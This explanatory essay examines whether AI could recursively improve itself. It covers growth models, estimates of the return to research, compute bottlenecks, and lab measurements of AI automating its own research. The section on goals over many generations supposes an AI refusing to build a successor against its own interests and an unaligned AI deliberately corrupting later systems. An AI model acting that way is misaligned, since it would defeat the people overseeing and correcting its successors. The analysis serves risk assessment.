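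This is fair evidence that intelligence did not suddenly become much harder to improve as it approached the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, or about a mind that improves itself. Natural selection acted on brains from outside, and slow gains were enough because it had millions of years.

Much of the human advantage may also have come from crossing the threshold to language, which can only happen once. People speak and write, so their knowledge accumulates, while each chimpanzee has to learn most things for itself. An AI trained on human writing already has much of that benefit. Yudkowsky grants that such thresholds exist but doubts that humans have crossed all of them, or are even 99% of the way across this one, because people can't copy skills to each other as AIs might.

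### Four things that people often confuse

Cunningham and colleagues separate four ideas that writers often run together under the name "recursive self-improvement".

A **feedback loop** exists when a system's output later becomes its input. Most technologies arguably have one, and AI has had one for a long time. If 1,000 engineers use a coding assistant to build a better one, and it saves each of them an hour a day, that is a feedback loop, even though the assistant couldn't do their jobs.

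Research is **automatable** when AI can by itself make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people, for example because a regulator requires it.

Research can be fully automated without speeding up. A laboratory might have AI do all its research on a fixed number of chips and double the AI's efficiency in a year. The chips could then run twice as many AI researchers. If each further doubling took four times as much work as the one before, the next would take two years and the one after that would take four.

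**Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI is enough to make AI progress speed up, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. If each doubling in the same laboratory took only one and a half times as much work as the last, the first would take 12 months, the second nine, and the third less than seven. The laboratory can keep its human researchers under this definition, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on adding more.

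Cunningham and colleagues define an **intelligence explosion** as AI capability reaching infinity in finite time. Mathematically, the laboratory's shrinking doublings would do this, because infinitely many of them fit into four years. In reality, something would stop the process first, such as a physical limit or a training run that can't be made any shorter.

Ord points out that even in a mathematical model, progress can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. Suppose each generation takes six months to train. The first successor is twice as capable as the original, the second is three times as capable as the first, and the third is four times as capable as the second. Capability has risen 24-fold in 18 months and is still accelerating, but only a finite number of generations fit before any given date.

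Good and Chalmers used "explosion" more loosely, for a rapid rise far beyond human intelligence. An acceleration that lasted long enough would be an explosion in their sense. The looser meaning is more useful for planning safety work, because a thousandfold rise that levels off could be as dangerous as one with no limit.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Cunningham and colleagues cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others (2020), who found that ideas become harder to find in many industries. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. If AI is like these fields, a fixed number of equally able researchers will progress more and more slowly.

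But unlike a better tractor, a better AI may do research in its own field, and if it is more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of it. Research effort can then grow without anybody hiring more people. Bloom's evidence therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on whether AI adds to the research effort faster than the problems get harder.

Chalmers adds that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing was not so different from an average person, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This comparison is weaker support because it shows that ability can matter a great deal for one invention, but not whether the next invention will be harder.

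### Separate skills and accumulated knowledge

Hanson challenges Good in a different way, arguing that a mind's power comes mostly from the many things it knows. If so, there may be no central faculty for an AI to improve. A system could become brilliant at designing algorithms without learning anything about running a hospital.

The second version of Chalmers's argument partly answers this, since it needs only one self-amplifying skill and some useful skills that improve with it. He adds that even if design ability did not directly improve a system's skill in a field such as medicine, it might make the system better at building others that have that skill.

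Yudkowsky also describes a view he attributes to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, any single AI would contribute only a tiny share of the world's progress in computer science, so AI would improve mainly through the work of the whole economy. Yudkowsky replies that the world puts much less effort into any one problem than its population suggests, because most people aren't scientists and scientists often duplicate each other's work.

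Even so, a lack of knowledge could slow the process down. An AI can't work out by thinking alone what a factory's broken machines have in common if nobody has recorded the faults. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering may give only a one-off boost, but AI could help create new training tasks, so the data might improve along with the models.

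### Waiting for experiments

AI research involves testing ideas as well as having them. Suppose a project takes four weeks of thinking and four weeks of experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project still takes 4.4 weeks. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take four weeks, half as long as it did originally.

Experiments also need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If every new idea needs a large test, a million AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips.

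A more capable AI might choose its experiments better, run smaller ones, or earn money to buy more chips. But the findings of Gundlach and colleagues about scale limit how much smaller experiments can help, because a method that looks useless in a small test may be the best one in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep adding compute. If chips were scarce, researchers might look for, and find, methods that work well at small scale.

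The need for experiments is a good reason to doubt that an AI could become superintelligent in a few days by thinking about its own design. It is a weaker reason to doubt an acceleration over several years, because there would be time to run many experiments and build more data centres.

### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

AI may improve fastest at work that a computer can check automatically. A computer can test whether a program runs faster, but people may not know for years whether a new research direction was a good choice. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones continue to improve slowly.

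Uneven progress could also cause a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency can't double. Some parts of AI development also have little room for improvement. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, better software can at most double the chip's output.

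These gains could still spread. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it, and either discovery could improve its broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think such spillovers are possible, but that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, since AI doesn't have to be general to do harm. For example, it's easy to check whether a cyberattack succeeded, because the attacker either gets into the network or doesn't.

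### Why human intelligence has not exploded

People have studied human thinking for thousands of years without becoming superintelligent. On the face of it, this is evidence that an intelligent system can't improve itself very far.

Yudkowsky answers that agriculture, science and computers made humanity far more powerful, but no inventor could use those gains to enlarge her brain, speed up her neurons or change how they learn. An AI could run on more chips and change its own program. Chalmers thinks enhanced human brains might also start an intelligence explosion, but expects biology to limit how fast they could think.

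This reply is convincing about adding chips or copies, which an AI can do without understanding its own mind. Editing that mind is harder because it requires knowing what to change. Developers can already alter every number inside a model, but they rarely know which changes would make it more intelligent. They mostly improve models by training them further or building new ones. An AI with access to its own numbers would face the same problem at first.

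Human history also contains a slower kind of acceleration. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer showing that over the last million years, population and the economy grew faster as the population rose. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology could support more people. This loop worked even though human brains could not be edited or copied, so the human record is at best weak evidence against self-improvement by AI. It is also weak evidence for a sudden takeoff, because the loop took a very long time.

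### What happens to goals over many generations

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that somebody decides to prevent it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government probably wouldn't prevent one, because a foreign power might then build the more intelligent machine first. An AI might itself refuse to build a successor if it judged this to be against its interests.

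If AI improves itself effectively and nobody stops it, people will have less time to find and correct mistakes, and the same mistake may appear in many systems. Chalmers expects early systems' values to influence those of the systems they create, so an AI that valued scientific progress would build successors that valued it too. A harmful goal could persist in the same way. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one.

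Goals could also change by accident. Suppose each AI has a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact. Over 49 generations, as in the earlier example, the chance that the original goals survive is 0.99^49, or about 61%. People would have almost half a century to notice a change if each generation took a year, but less than a year if each took a week.

AI systems might also get harder to inspect. I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. People who didn't understand those principles would have to rely on the AI that designed a system to check it, and that AI might share the system's flaws. This is a strong reason to do friendly AI work before AI takes over the design of its successors.

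If the loop is weak, AI will make researchers more productive, but progress will still depend on companies' supply of researchers and chips, which outsiders can track. People will also remain involved in designing each generation of AI, so they will have more opportunities to test it before it helps build the next. Friendly AI work could then rely more on learning from each new system. But that only helps if people use the time between generations to look for problems, which a company in a close race may not do.

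## When self-improvement would sustain itself

AI progress speeds up if better AI adds to research effort faster than improvements get harder to find, and fades if it doesn't. Economists compare the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology.

### Jones's equation

The equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which in this case means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. The other two symbols determine how progress changes as L and A grow:

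- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate halves each time A quadruples, unless somebody adds researchers.

Growth therefore keeps slowing if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

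### Replacing researchers with AI

Suppose AI becomes able to do research as well as people can. Making the AI twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of AI labour is C × A, where C is the computing power they run on. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays the same, growth accelerates when the exponent of A is above 1, that is, when λ is larger than β. The gain from more AI researchers then outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

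Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because the individual AI researchers don't become more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

Researchers use the letter r for two different numbers in this equation. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1+λ−β. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses it for the return to research, λ/β. Both numbers equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the growth exponent is 1.3 and the return to research is 2.

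If the return to research is 1.2, doubling the research effort eventually makes AI 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. That increase is larger than the doubling that produced it. If the return is 0.8, the chips can run only 1.74 times as many, and growth slows down.

Small differences in the growth exponent have enormous effects after a few years. Every row of the table starts from A = 1 with a rate constant of 1 a year, so A initially rises by one unit a year.

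| Growth exponent | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 98 | 3,125 |

With an exponent of 1.2, A reaches 100,000 halfway through the fifth year and grows without bound as the end of that year approaches. Yet after one year the highest figure in the table is only about 36% above the lowest. Measurements of AI capability are rough, so someone watching during the first year could easily fail to tell which row of the table applied.

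### Growth without an asymptote

In equations that raise A to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord showed in August 2026 that other equations don't have this property. One of them is:

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 1, it stays there, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If it starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. A grows much faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. Ord thinks such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the total rises, for instance by learning a little from the others. He admits that a small amount of duplication, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily prevent it.

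His more important correction concerns the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. In Jones's equation every gain feeds back immediately, but developers have to train and test a new model before it can do any research. There can be an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

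In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case with a vertical asymptote. AIs work on making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to make and install the new chips, the computers are 32 times as fast after four years as at the start, and 512 times as fast a year later. Progress is still extraordinarily fast, but the growth is now exponential and the speed never becomes infinite.

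Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines may take decades, and finding a better way to train models from scratch takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds, but this leaves the underlying model unchanged, so he expects the gains to run out quickly. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth once the generation time reached its minimum, and eventually level off.

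*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits acceleration. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to compare the research productivity an improvement adds with the productivity lost as further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. If it is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many chips and researchers a company adds.

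In Burtsev's model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that the number is above 1, and a company's number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration.

The industry as a whole can also sustain an acceleration that no single company could sustain alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gets another 0.5 from the other's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. A regulator who measured only each laboratory's internal loop would conclude that neither could sustain an acceleration.

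### Estimates of the return to research

If research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown at steady rates, researchers can estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles, the return is 2.

The difficulty is in measuring the two growth rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the available methods and warned that the estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists the main results for software and adds one of his own. They include an estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

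| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency growth in several domains | None listed | 1–4 |

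Three of these ranges include values both above and below 1, and the other two begin at about 1, so the evidence leans slightly towards a return above 1. But the estimates are not fully independent, because both of Davidson's papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and others. Some of the evidence also comes from chess programs and image recognition, and nobody knows how well those represent research on today's largest models.

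The estimates may also be too high for a laboratory that can't add training compute. Past gains in efficiency came while developers were rapidly adding compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many of those gains depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model, where capability equals training compute T multiplied by either A or T, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases.

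#### Efficiency and the share of tasks

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation assumes that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks. AI progress increases both the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work a chip can do on tasks AI has already taken over. Acceleration requires a return above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only the share of tasks grows, the chips supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks.

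The return on efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table. Tadepalli puts the return on the share of tasks at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He based that figure on METR's time horizons and on how research work divides between short and long tasks, and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs at random from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving affects the result more than uncertainty about all his other inputs combined, so measuring that rate better would help most.

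### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

Tadepalli's model covers only whether AI can replace human thinking. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back research even if AI labour were unlimited.

How serious this bottleneck would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power count equally in research, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as much labour but no more chips. If the elasticity is 2, its effective research effort rises about 266-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, its effective research effort nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it.

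Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for self-improvement:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the usual one, that λ exceeds β.
- If it is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, and λ multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed β. With a share of one half, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth fades, although it would accelerate under the usual condition.
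- If it is below 1, growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But in that case human researchers alone could set off an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

The estimate of the elasticity is based on how four AI companies responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace staff with chips will respond by buying so much more computing that wages become a smaller share of its research costs. The wage share did fall at these companies, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

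But frontier models also became much larger during those years. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest training run to be useful, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which on that assumption suggests that they couldn't do without it. Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of −0.10 when they used the number of such experiments in place of raw computing power. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

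The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. They include only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the wages are estimates. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that companies always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 implies a very different ratio. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong, especially the second.

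Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated computing prices differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. Relying on the higher figure would therefore be unwise.

Eth and Davidson think researchers could get around the bottleneck, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. Researchers could then run more tests each year on the same chips if they can test new ideas on models about as capable as last year's, but not if every test needs as much computing power as a run near the frontier. A company could find out which is true by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest asking research managers how much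 faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues get around the question of exactly how people, AI and chips combine in research. They need only the amount by which research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, which companies might be able to measure directly. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

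return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

They take the return to research to be 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, the score rose by about 6.5 points for every 2.72-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Assuming better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the response of capability to efficiency is also 6.5. For self-improvement to sustain itself, the response of research effort to capability must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

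One more index point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes roughly 15% more research effort if the return to research is 1. If the extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, that gain supplies the extra effort needed for the next point, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

To test whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Sonnet was released. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At 15% per point, research would have become more than nine times as productive.

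The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes engineers' own work, and labour is only one part of research, so total research effort would have risen by less. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the staff gave their estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

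An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain. The recent figure would then be 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the recent figure would be 9% again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but was getting stronger and could reach that point in the near future.

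The threshold depends heavily on the return to research. At Ho and Whitfill's return of 1.89, it is about 8%, slightly below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a slower estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, in which efficiency at the frontier rose 2.5-fold a year. If research effort tripled each year, the return would then be 0.83 and the threshold about 18%. Effort may be growing faster than that as companies devote more chips to running AI researchers, which would lower the return further. Based on the figures available in 2026, AI was therefore more likely than not below the threshold, but those figures are far too rough to show how close it was.

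### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI could reach the threshold and later fall back below it. In one version of Burtsev's model, research becomes steadily harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. If the reproduction number starts at 2 and AI's contribution to research stays equally strong, the number falls to 1 when AI is halfway to the limit. Beyond that point, improvements no longer amplify one another, although a major scientific advance could move the limit further away.

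Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. People kept finding improvements at a steadier cost, estimated at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The experiment covered a single training task, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory where AI works on every part of the process.

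Even a temporary spurt could be very large. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, three years of progress is 42 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If AI advanced that far again in a year, institutions would have very little time to respond, even if progress then returned to its old pace.

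In a narrow acceleration, AI research speeds up, but progress in broad capabilities could even slow down. The laboratory in the earlier example doubled its algorithmic efficiency in 12 months, then nine, then less than seven. Suppose these doublings also made its AI more useful in the wider economy, by ten points on some scale, then five, then two and a half. Broad capability would then rise by 0.83 points a month during the first doubling, 0.56 during the second and 0.37 during the third.

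Whether an acceleration looks narrow or broad also depends on what people measure. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if AI became perfectly reliable at just the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

### The loop through revenue and chips

The calculations so far have held computing power fixed, but companies also earn more money from more capable AI and can spend it on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model, and in the simplest case the strengths of the channels add together. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, extra training compute and data contribute 0.3, and extra chips for experiments and AI researchers contribute 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress can keep accelerating even though the software loop alone would fade. A compute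 bottleneck that stopped a software explosion might therefore only delay the acceleration until companies had bought more chips.

This loop is slower because companies have to raise money, build data centres and find electricity for them. It is already operating to some extent. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and the world's total AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. But investors still provide much of the money AI companies spend, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn. If they lost confidence, spending on chips could fall even while models were improving.

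Local opposition can also slow it down. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The size of the economy is another limit. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue that tripled every year would be earning $100 trillion, about as much as the whole world produces in a year, in a little over six years. Growth in AI spending would have to slow long before that, unless AI had made the world economy grow much faster.

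## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Whether AI progress can keep accelerating itself depends largely on how much each new model raises research productivity. People have tried to estimate this by timing programmers, surveying staff, counting the work AI does inside laboratories, and checking whether models are improving faster.

### Timing programmers and asking staff

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked through 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

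The slowdown result is now out of date. Those programmers used much weaker models than today's, on code they already understood, and they were not doing AI research. Their mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because many later figures also rely on people's estimates of their own speed.

In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, people said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The question excluded projects they would not have worked on without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

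The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much lower the true speedup may be. Its programmers thought they had saved 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold, and METR's range of 1.4 to 2 would become roughly 0.9 to 1.3. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI by this much, now that they often hand over whole tasks and can see the result. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

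A better study would randomly give researchers an older or a newer model and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they most want. It would measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model, which determines whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. Most existing studies instead compare using AI with not using it.

### Anthropic's figures

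*When AI builds itself* also reports several measurements from Anthropic's records and tests:

| Measurement | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Longer code isn't better code |
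| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | Claude judged the results |
| Speedup of a small model's training code | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Fixed goal, and code with much room to improve |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, best model of November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Only moments when the researcher had gone wrong |

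"Merged" code is code the company has accepted into its shared codebase. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In the training-code test, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so the later Claude model is far better than people at this task. But Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real training speedup, because the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains Claude.

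The test of research judgement used 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude saw only the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared this proposal with the researcher's choice. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

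If Claude's suggestions beat people's 64% of the time when people choose badly and 20% of the time when they choose well, Claude's would be better more than half the time overall only if people chose badly in more than 68% of cases. Claude could still help a great deal by offering a second opinion at moments of doubt, but it would be a poor replacement for a good researcher who made every decision alone.

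#### The R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic published an index meant to cover its research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for outsiders to see how far AI is building its own successors. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

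Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic based on Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led less than 1% of the work covered by the index in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would directly affect the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of any standard method. A company that wanted a reassuring or impressive figure would also have some freedom to decide what counts as one task.

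Even a perfect rating would not show how much faster research is going. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the company's time and now take none. The same research would then take 74% as long as before, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's work.

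### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

OpenAI's researchers have taken up such systems quickly, according to the company's own data. Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

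However, an agent's day is not equivalent to a person's, because an agent that spends eight hours on the wrong idea still adds a full day to the total. OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed, using an AI classifier to judge tasks whose outcome it could check. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern works under direction.

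The agents also contribute more to some stages of research than to others. OpenAI sorted their output into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category this year, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. The clearest benefit may be in troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall this year, and one has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements.

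In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat in 2026. OpenAI itself doesn't expect the overall pace of research to match its usage figures. It reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since January 2025. But its computing power also grew greatly over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

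### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Companies make progress when an improvement ends up in a working model. Burtsev calls the share of AI's potential contribution that reaches this stage "operational closure". This share can be low even when agents work entirely on their own, because their results may fail evaluation or nobody may have the chips to test them. People can remain closely involved without lowering it, provided they check and use the agents' work efficiently.

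Suppose engineers used to propose 10 changes a week and reviewers could check 20. With AI, the engineers propose 80, but the reviewers can still check only 20. Proposed changes have risen eightfold, but the number that reach the product has at most doubled. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude also review every proposed change. In a test on past incidents on its website, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them before they reached users.

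The same thing seems to happen in ordinary software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Unlike a typical software firm, an AI laboratory can use a faster training program without persuading customers to download it, but it still has to find out which of its new programs are worth using.

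Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

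Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may be strict judges of work on their own subject. But the outcome fits the rest of the evidence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but the models seldom solve complex debugging problems.

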